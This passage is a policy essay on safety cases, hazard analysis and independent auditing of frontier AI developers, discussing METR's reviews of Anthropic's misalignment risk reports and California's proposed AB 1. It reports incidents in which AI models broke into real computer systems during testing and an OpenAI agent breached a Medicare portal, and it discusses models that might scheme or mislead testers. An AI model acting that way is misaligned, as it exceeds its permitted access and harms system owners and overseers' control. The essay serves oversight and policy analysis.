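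*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is one of two papers from that year on which much later work has built. It sketches a safety case in which the first item of evidence is a report on how the developer identified risks, including its methodology and any outside verification. A developer that followed the sketch would already be doing what Mylius recommends.

Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. They also require a safety case to state its scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds and the changes that would require a new one. Their example is generous, since the safety case remains valid through a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and through further training with roughly a tenth of the original computing power. Retraining a model for better-worded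 answers would probably use much less than that, so it would not trigger a new safety case and the failing filter would be missed. The developer would also have to list the types of change that require a new safety case.

### What AI companies and researchers have produced since 2024

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is capable enough, a developer has to argue instead, for instance, that its controls would stop the model from causing harm or that the model reliably behaves well. In 2024 nobody had well-established methods for supporting those arguments.

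Some developers can no longer argue that their models are too weak to pose certain dangers. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, so it could no longer make that argument about Astra's cyber risks. A safety case for such a model depends on its safeguards, and therefore on how thoroughly the company has looked for ways they could fail.

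Most published work on AI safety cases consists of templates and sketches. Researchers have written them for cyberattacks, for models that might scheme against their developers, and for a company that restricts a model it doesn't trust (the sketch Mylius analysed). The York researchers welcome the interest but think that most of this work starts too late. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases instead rely on tests, done shortly before release, that found no dangerous behaviour.

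*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers generally don't supply customers with safety cases for their models. It gives the hypothetical example of a robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working beside people. The manufacturer needs a safety case for its robots, and part of that case depends on the model. The researchers could start from a safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind had published, but without a safety case from the model's developer, a real manufacturer would have to work out most of that part itself.

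### What British oil platforms have to submit

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Like the release board in the hospital example, they were mistaken about the state of the equipment. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit safety cases, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory.

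The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The company that runs a platform writes the safety case. It has to describe, among other things:

- the platform's layout, equipment, surroundings and limits for safe operation
- its system for managing safety, which must cover how it identifies major hazards and judges their likelihood and consequences
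- how it prevents fires and explosions, and how people would shelter and escape
- how an outside verifier checks the equipment that matters most for safety
- how workers took part in preparing the safety case

An operator planning a new platform first submits its design, with a summary of the other designs it considered and its reasons for choosing the one it did. An AI equivalent would be a note, written before training, that describes the ways of building or releasing a model that the developer rejected.

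Like the AI laws, the lists of required contents don't prescribe a technique for finding hazards. The important difference is that the operator can't run the platform until a partnership between the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the government's offshore environmental regulator accepts its safety case. California receives documents from AI developers but doesn't have to approve them.

Operators must also keep the safety case up to date, and they may not make a "material" change until the regulator has accepted a revised version. Deciding what counts as material is difficult enough that the industry association Offshore Energies UK offers its members *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*. AI developers would need similar guidance, because they change their products far more often than operators rebuild oil platforms.

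Operators don't normally publish their safety cases. Members of the public can request documents the regulator holds under freedom of information law and its environmental counterpart, as HSE's *Freedom of Information* explains, but they may get only part of what they want. HSE released its report on a blowout at the Elgin offshore field with redactions, which the Information Commissioner's Office (2016) upheld. HSE also released part of a safety report for an onshore fuel depot at Redcliffe Bay, but withheld the rest on grounds of national security and public safety. The Information Commissioner's Office (2020) did not uphold the complaint about the withheld material, but criticised HSE for missing its deadlines.

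The offshore precedent therefore supports giving a regulator everything, but it gives much less support for publishing it. There is a good reason to publish more about AI, though. According to HSE's *Safety cases*, the offshore rules aim to reduce the risks to people who work on the installations or in connected activities. Those workers help prepare the safety case and can see the equipment themselves. A patient whose hospital depends on a developer's filter can do neither, and may never have heard of the developer.

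### Would disclosure help attackers?

Publishing some details would clearly help attackers, such as the exact wording that got past a filter or the fact that nobody monitors a service at weekends. But the description of the hazard in the invented entry would not help them, because criminals already know that a model might give out attack instructions. Disclosing the method, the people consulted and the date of the last test would not help them either.

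Disclosure is harder when a company has found a hazard but not yet fixed it, because even a short description could help attackers find it. The company could tell the regulator at once and the public later, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The regulator should set the date of public disclosure, since a company could otherwise delay it for years by describing the hazard as unfixed.

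Mylius suggests that early disclosure to government would also let officials use a company's loss scenarios to write emergency plans and run exercises. They would need the detailed scenarios, including those that the public should not see.

### Would companies give away trade secrets?

A company can name its hazard analysis method with little benefit to competitors, because methods such as STPA and HAZOP are public. Its tests, training methods and safeguards, however, may be valuable secrets.

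A good list of hazards is valuable to rivals, who could copy it without paying for the analysis. Such copying is unfair to the company that did the work, but it makes everybody else safer. Mylius thinks developers could save money by sharing parts of their analyses. He compares this to the car industry, where manufacturers use a common software architecture for electronic controllers and report lower development costs.

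SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets, although the law firm ZwillGen warns developers that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. A fixed set of fields would make redactions easier to judge. If a company replaces its list of exclusions with "withheld as a trade secret", readers know that a list exists, whereas they may not notice if a ten-page essay on safety omits the subject.

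### Would a list of hazards be used in court?

A written hazard assessment would probably be used against the developer in court, and this objection is harder to answer. If a patient died after an attack and the family's lawyers found that the developer had listed the hazard, estimated its likelihood and accepted it, they would quote that entry to the jury. Buhl and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators could use a safety case after an incident to judge whether a developer was negligent. A cautious company might therefore record fewer hazards or look for fewer.

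Part of the answer is to require developers to report what they have done instead of promising what they will do. A company can break a promise to repeat every test after retraining, and lawyers' awareness of this may help explain why Stelling and colleagues found so many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A statement that the company tested version 4.1 in March can get it into trouble only if the statement is false or misleading.

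The family's lawyers would still have an accurate record that the company knew of the danger. The same record may help a company that acted sensibly, because it shows what the company did and why. Legislators could go further and stop courts from treating a listed hazard as an admission of fault, but this would also protect careless companies and could deprive victims of their best evidence. A reasonable compromise might be to limit this protection to hazards that the company reported promptly and was reducing on a published schedule.

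### Would companies write what readers want to see?

A company that knows journalists will read its hazard list has a reason to make the list look thorough and the dangers look small. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a safety case that exists to satisfy a reader and has little effect on the engineering. The official review of the Nimrod crash also described this failing. Leveson is among the critics who think safety cases can give false assurance.

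Barrett and colleagues worry that companies working under time pressure will use AI models to generate documents that look coherent although nobody at the company understands them. They propose testing the executive who decides whether to accept a risk. Before accepting it, she would have to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it. She would also have to record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed these tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

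*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, reached a similar view from the history of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI, an American advocacy group, repeats the report's conclusion that transparency "alone is insufficient" in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argues for compulsory outside verification.

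Specific fields help a little, because inventing a test date, a version number and the number of failures means lying about facts that other records may contradict. A company can write that it "rigorously assesses emerging risks" without having done much. The best protection is to treat the published entry as an extract from the papers the team wrote while it was working, since a company that writes a separate account for the public can make it as reassuring as it likes.

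### Who should see what?

Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would see redacted or aggregated figures, and an auditor bound by confidentiality, who could be a contractor or a national AI safety institute, would see the rest. It makes sense to separate what an auditor inspects at the company from what the company sends to a regulator, because documents held by a public body can leak, and outsiders can request them unless the law makes an exception. The table applies this to the fields in the invented entry.

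| Fields | Public | Regulator only | Auditor, at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, boundary and people consulted | The method, the boundary, and people's roles | Their names and employers | Notes from the sessions |
| Losses, hazards and exclusions | All of them, unless the description would help an attacker | Those withheld from the public, with reasons | Earlier drafts, including deleted hazards |
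| Scenarios | A general description | The full steps | The requests that got past safeguards |
| Estimates and remaining risk | The range and the company's limit | The calculation and its sources | Each expert's original answers |
| Safeguards | What was tested, when, on which version, with what result | Detailed test reports | The safeguard itself, with its logs |
| Acceptance, triggers and changes | The role of the person who accepted the risk, the triggers and a dated log | The full reasons for accepting it | The papers that person saw |

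Evidence about how controls work from day to day also belongs in the on-site column. Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to see how long staff take to respond to an alert, how much AI-written code each human reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the security rules are open and how old they are. One exception may be harmless, but 40 that nobody has reviewed for a year suggest that staff no longer follow the written controls. A company could publish the number of open exceptions and their average age without revealing to attackers which rules have been relaxed.

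Disclosing most of the items in the public column would cost very little for a company that already keeps proper records. The main expense would fall on companies that have to start keeping them. Someone who has seen the full documents has to confirm that the public entry is a fair extract, because readers who see only the extract can't check this themselves.

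## Who could check an assessment, and what would a check establish?

Someone who has seen the full documents could confirm that the public entry is a fair extract. She could also ask whether the company followed its own process, whether that process could find the important hazards, and whether the company is right about the size of the risk. People call all of this "auditing", but the questions need different evidence and can have different answers. The table applies them to the hospital example, in which a developer retrained its model to word its answers better and released it with a filter tested on the earlier version.

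| Question | What the examiner needs | What she would find in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its process? | The written procedure and records of what staff did | Yes. The procedure asks for new tests only after a change that might add abilities, and the engineers reasonably decided that this one would not |
| Could the process find the important hazards? | The questions that analysts asked, their exclusions, and other people's ideas about what could go wrong | No. Nobody had to ask whether the filter still works when the model changes |
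| Is the conclusion about risk correct? | The model, its safeguards and facts about the outside world | She can't tell until somebody tests the filter on the new version |

The company passes the compliance check because it wrote the rules it is checked against. If its procedure never mentions the filter, staff can follow the procedure perfectly and never test the filter, so full compliance is compatible with almost any level of risk.

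Compliance is still worth checking, because some failures are gaps between what a company says it does and what happens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For about eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. An auditor who compared the list of safeguards with the records of use could have found the gap much sooner, without estimating how likely a biological attack is.

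A weak argument can also lead to a correct conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before automating it completely.

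METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If METR had published only its verdict on the risk, readers would have learned that Anthropic was right but not that its reasoning had faults. Anthropic could then have reused the same argument for a stronger model, for which the conclusion might be false.

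### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants distinguish levels of assurance by how much work supports an opinion. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, though not certainty. The auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fair in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, because the auditor mostly questions staff and looks for unusual figures. She then gives a negative conclusion, namely that nothing came to her attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. Annual accounts usually get reasonable assurance, while half-yearly or quarterly ones often get limited assurance or none.

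Suppose a developer's procedure requires a filter test before every release, but the developer skipped the test for three of the 60 versions it released last year. An auditor who checks five releases at random has a 77% chance of missing all three. For one who checks 40, the chance is about 3%. Either auditor could truthfully report finding no fault, so readers need to know how many releases the auditor checked.

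An auditor also needs criteria to measure against. For accounts, these are the accounting rules. For compliance, the company's own framework can provide them if it is specific enough. An auditor could check compliance with "we repeat the filter test before every release" but not with "we test as appropriate". It is much harder to give reasonable assurance that a company searched properly for hazards, because no standard defines a proper search. It is harder still to give assurance that the risk of catastrophe is low, since that claim is partly a forecast.

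Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, thinks the current talk of verification and auditing is getting ahead of the science (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have outside evaluators work as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk, collecting evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Her argument applies better to measuring the size of the risk than to checking compliance, because noticing that a filter was switched off did not require a mature science of AI risk.

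Even without a standard, an examiner can estimate how many hazards a company missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose she writes her own list before reading the company's. The company has 40 hazards, she has 30, and 24 appear on both lists, so the company found 80% of hers. If hers are a fair sample of all the hazards, the company's 40 are about 80% of the total. That makes the total about 50, so about ten are missing from the company's list. She found six of those, and nobody has found the other four.

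The estimate will usually make the company's list look more complete than it is, because both lists contain the obvious hazards and people with similar training tend to overlook the same obscure ones. But the company can act on the six hazards she found, whatever the true total is.

### What did METR conclude about Anthropic?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most detailed public examples of outside examination at a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of mid-July. In the part on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

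Anthropic built its case on eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The seventh, which Anthropic covers in about two pages, is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Critics such as Mylius complain that developers do not show that their lists of risks are sufficient, so a company that claims this openly has made an advance, because reviewers can dispute the claim.

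In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

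Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

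The reason for their agreement affects how long it will last. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. According to the reviewers, Anthropic's methods might miss that increase. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out the finding most relevant to future models.

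The review is closer to a second opinion based on documents alone than to either of the accountants' categories. The reviewers had too little access to give reasonable assurance. They had also found far too many problems to use the usual wording of limited assurance, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone could therefore have checked every argument in the public report and still formed too favourable a view. Anthropic did not hide that weaknesses existed, but it left out details of some of them to keep them from reaching search engines or the text used to train future models. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders therefore needed a reviewer with access to learn whether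 the omissions made the monitoring look better or worse than it was.

### Does more access help the public?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much greater access than before. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared drafts of its report and some other material.

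The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside examiner is useful here because a company has an interest in deciding that it has not crossed its own threshold.

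The public saw less of the evidence, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

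The October reviewers could publish their whole review, but they had seen little. The November team saw a great deal but had to leave out much of what had persuaded it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra wants to avoid this reliance on trust. She argues that published evidence lets outside scientists form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

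Full publication isn't realistic when the evidence includes a company's research methods. A second examiner could see the redacted material and report only whether she agrees with the first. The company would give up little additional secrecy, and if the two examiners disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was less clear than either report suggested.

### Who chooses the examiner, and who pays?

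In an ordinary audit, the company pays the auditor and has some say in choosing one, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois will use a version of this arrangement from 2028, when large developers must hire independent auditors. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Johnson counts conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology among the problems facing California's lawmakers.

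Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a non-profit that raises money from donors, is better placed to meet the financial part of that test than a consultancy such as Accenture, which needs to keep its clients. Anthropic uses both, as well as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

Assessors can depend on developers for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

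The point about authority is the strongest of these. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. American national banks pay fees for their supervision but can't dismiss a supervisor whose findings they dislike. Anthropic chose METR, and in the October review it kept a right to stop publication.

Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. Five weeks after the essay appeared, METR published its "far from adequate" verdict, and Anthropic did not use its veto.

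Preparing for outside examination has also exposed at least one serious mistake. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Staff found the missing set before METR had examined anything, so part of the benefit came from having to hand over complete records.

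These examples come from a company that volunteered, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if an evaluator wanted to publish something that threatened a major release, or if a less willing company had to be examined. For those cases, someone other than the developer has to appoint the examiner and guarantee the examiner's access.

### California's path to compulsory checks

California came close to requiring audits in 2025. A draft of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the law passed. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal with the examiners instead:

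- SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety and risk.
- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether models and systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Auditors under AB 1405 check compliance, while verification organisations are closer to judging the risk itself, so the division roughly follows two of the three questions. Whether anyone would examine how a developer looks for hazards depends on the criteria the state writes.

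The two laws provide for examiners but give frontier developers little reason to use them. On 18 September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked officials to consider how the state could change that. Newsom wanted advice on requiring large developers to embed verification organisations in their labs, and on having outsiders verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. He also asked about a verified "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The order gave California's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps under the auditor law.

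The agency's report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

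The baseline standards may matter more than the better-known proposal for a shutdown power. Auditors now have to measure companies against frameworks the companies wrote themselves. If the state's standards specified what a developer must record about its search for hazards, an auditor could fail a company for an inadequate search even if the company had kept every commitment in its own framework.

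### What would AB 1 require?

On 7 December 2026 a bill to make outside examination compulsory reached the California legislature. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the main provisions of the bill, AB 1, which would amend SB 53:

- Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.
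- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
- Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about one.

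The duty to assess would fill a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they approach catastrophic risk but does not expressly require them to look for hazards. Requiring the first assessment before internal use also makes sense, because this summer's break-ins happened during testing. An assessment done just before release would have been too late to prevent them.

Embedded evaluators and most of the other strict requirements would apply to "large frontier developers", which AB 1 defines as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 instead uses annual revenue above $500 million. The spending test would cover a company that sells almost nothing but has raised billions from investors and could train a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵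 calculations, the figure the European Union uses. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

If the state assigned evaluators, a company could not pick a friendly one or threaten to replace a hostile one. This would address the most serious objection to METR's position at Anthropic. But officials might choose evaluators for political reasons or choose them badly. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some existing evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. An official might find it easier to appoint a less knowledgeable firm that nobody objects to.

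The duty to assess also leaves much open to interpretation. As with the Illinois audits, an evaluator could confirm that a company held a workshop, but could not judge whether it was good enough without state standards like those the November report recommends.

SB 27, another bill introduced on the same day, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research and development, among other restrictions. That share is easier for examiners to measure. An auditor could check it against records of computer use and might well reach reasonable assurance. But a company could respect the limit and still overlook a hazard in the models it builds.

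AB 1 is at the start of the legislative process. California's constitution normally prevents legislators from acting on a bill for 30 days after its introduction, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, expects that legislators will still have to fix technical problems in the text.

### Are there enough qualified people?

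Six METR employees are working inside one company. The European Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. California would need evaluators at every large developer, and Illinois will need auditors within about a month of California's December 2027 deadline. Singer and colleagues say California has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

Training more people will take time, and it is hard to require both expertise and independence. The people who best understand how a frontier model can mislead its testers have often worked at an AI company or alongside people who do. A strict independence rule would exclude many of them, while a loose one would invite the criticism that Gyges makes of METR. Mixed teams could help. An accountant with no background in AI can check whether staff tested each version before release, and a safety engineer from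 the chemical industry can notice that nobody asked about the filter. The few misalignment experts could then spend their time on questions only they can answer.

Examiners could also do better checks if they did not have to start from nothing at each company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside developers. A team that examines several companies can notice when one has not considered a hazard that the others take seriously. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded to METR's new access with the related point that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise also matter.

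Outside examiners also introduce some risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation with employee-like access to several developers would be an attractive target. Evaluators can also make ordinary mistakes. All four break-ins that Anthropic described happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had left those tests connected to the open internet. A hazard analysis of a developer should therefore include its evaluators in the diagram.

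### What do the developers say?

The leading developers now accept outside examination in principle. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Johnson reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. The remaining disputes are mostly about who sets the rules and whether a company can refuse outside examination.

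Support for AB 1 from inside the companies has so far come from individuals, whose views do not commit their employers. Mowshowitz quotes favourable comments from several OpenAI employees and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called AB 1 and SB 27 urgent and hoped that Google would support them. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a formal co-sponsor of both bills.

Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and the company gave METR access before any law required it. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress, which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. There is a respectable case for one national rule, since a developer that has to satisfy different auditors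 in California, Illinois and New York may put more effort into paperwork than into safety. That case holds only if the national rule is at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces. Mowshowitz judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

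## Would structured assessment prevent harm?

An examiner can confirm that a company assessed its hazards well, but the assessment protects people only if the company does something differently as a result. The case for requiring structured assessment therefore depends on four premises:

1. Structured methods find hazards that informal ones miss.
2. Frontier developers are missing hazards of that kind.
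3. Developers change their decisions because of what an analysis finds.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost and the delay.

If any of these is false, a legal requirement would prevent little harm, although outsiders might still want the written record.

### Do structured methods find more than informal ones?

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius cites a pilot at Google to argue that STPA produces benefits quickly. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying the method to the reliability of Google's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

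If the engineers worked half-time, that is five months of one person's work, which is little work for four major incidents. But the incidents had already happened, and it is easier to connect a defect to an outage that everyone knows about. The figures come from 2021 slides by Tim Falzone, who leads STPA projects at Google, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so neither was neutral. The figures also include no comparison with a second pair of engineers who spent the same amount of time looking for defects using their own methods.

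Google's engineers gave a fuller example in a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association for people who run computer systems. One Google program lowers a service's computing allowance when the service doesn't use all of it. In 2021 the program received far too low a usage figure for a critical service, so it calculated an allowance below what the service needed. It delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of it, and the change caused a significant outage.

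The engineers had checked the calculation carefully but had paid less attention to the information going into it. In STPA, analysts examine both. According to the article, each analysis takes a matter of engineer-weeks, and the analyses have together found hundreds of scenarios that Google dealt with before they caused an outage. Nobody knows how many of those scenarios would have happened, so the number of outages prevented could be much smaller.

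The nearest thing to a comparison between structured and informal methods is in a Google podcast, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Google had designed new software to add road closures to its maps, and everyone who looked at the design had approved it. Klein, a Google engineer, asked the developers to spend an hour and a half on STPA, and they found three gaps. By the end, five engineers had spent a total of about 27 hours and found seven design flaws. Nobody had built the software yet, so they fixed the flaws by rewriting the design document.

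One flaw was that the software compared each new list of closures with the previous list and added only the differences to the map. If it failed to add a closure, that closure would be on both lists the next time, so the software would never add it and Google Maps could have sent drivers into a parade.

Ordinary reviewers had missed this, but they had not spent another 27 hours on the design. Five engineers who spent that time without any method would probably have found some of the flaws too. Klein, who calls himself a convert to STPA, also chose the example.

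More careful comparisons exist, but they test STPA against other structured methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. The students worked in three groups of seven on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group applied each technique to a different system and listed the rules the software must follow to be safe.

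| Technique | Share of all the rules listed | Share of the types of rule covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The shares in the second column add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers divided each list's length by the combined length of all three. If so, three equally productive techniques would get 33% each, and STPA's 44% does not mean that it missed more than half of the rules. STPA's lists were over a third longer than FMEA's but took almost a quarter longer to produce, so STPA produced only about 10% more rules per minute.

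The differences in the number of rules were statistically significant, but they come from nine group sessions with students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers did not score how important each rule was. Their research group was also developing software for STPA.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found a smaller difference. One researcher applied STPA to a system that automatically brakes a car before a collision and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, applied FMEA and found 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, so 11 appeared only in the STPA analysis and 8 only in the FMEA analysis. The STPA analysis gave more detailed causes. Because only one person applied each method, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the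 analyst.

The ecologist's estimate from the previous section, applied to these lists, puts the true number of hazards at about 36 to 42, depending on how the matches are counted. The two analysts together found 30 of them. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. Carlucci and colleagues similarly found that, for AI, STPA and two related methods revealed different problems, including safeguards that gradually lose their independence through ordinary variations in daily work.

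Judging by these studies, a systematic second review probably finds hazards that the first review missed. The evidence that STPA itself makes the difference is much weaker, and none of the studies compares a structured method with the expert workshops that frontier developers describe, with equal time for both.

### Are frontier developers missing such hazards?

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that people who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards before they occur. This group is much broader than frontier developers, who do hold workshops for this purpose. The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence, but they are easy to misinterpret.

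In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

With hindsight, an analyst needed to list the hazard of an agent gaining access to a computer system without the owner's permission. OpenAI had probably already listed something similar, because its governance framework covers both cyberattacks and loss of control. The breach is therefore poor evidence that the company had overlooked the hazard. OpenAI may have overlooked a particular way it could occur, or known about that possibility and thought it unlikely.

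The three months of silence suggest a gap that companies are more likely to miss. Either OpenAI did not notice the breach for some time, or it noticed and did not tell the government. An analyst who put "notify the affected organisation" on the diagram would have had to ask who should send the notice and what happens if it comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the month of the breach, had already noted that public documents named no specific person responsible for incident reporting, though OpenAI may have had one.

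The Anthropic break-ins, which began in tests accidentally left connected to the internet, are a clearer case. The hazard is that a model under test can reach computers outside the test. The unsafe control action is starting the test before anyone has confirmed that the environment is closed. An analyst would then have asked how Anthropic would find out if the environment was open. In fact, the company found the first three break-ins by searching old transcripts.

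But using STPA would not have guaranteed that anyone asked. All six losses in Mylius's demonstration, such as stolen code, fines and damage to reputation, fall on the AI company. He also placed the internet outside the system boundary and left out testing before deployment. These limits were reasonable for a demonstration about stolen code, and he notes that a full analysis could include losses to other people. Still, a company that copied his scope in September 2025 would have had little reason to consider whether a test could let a model into a stranger's computer.

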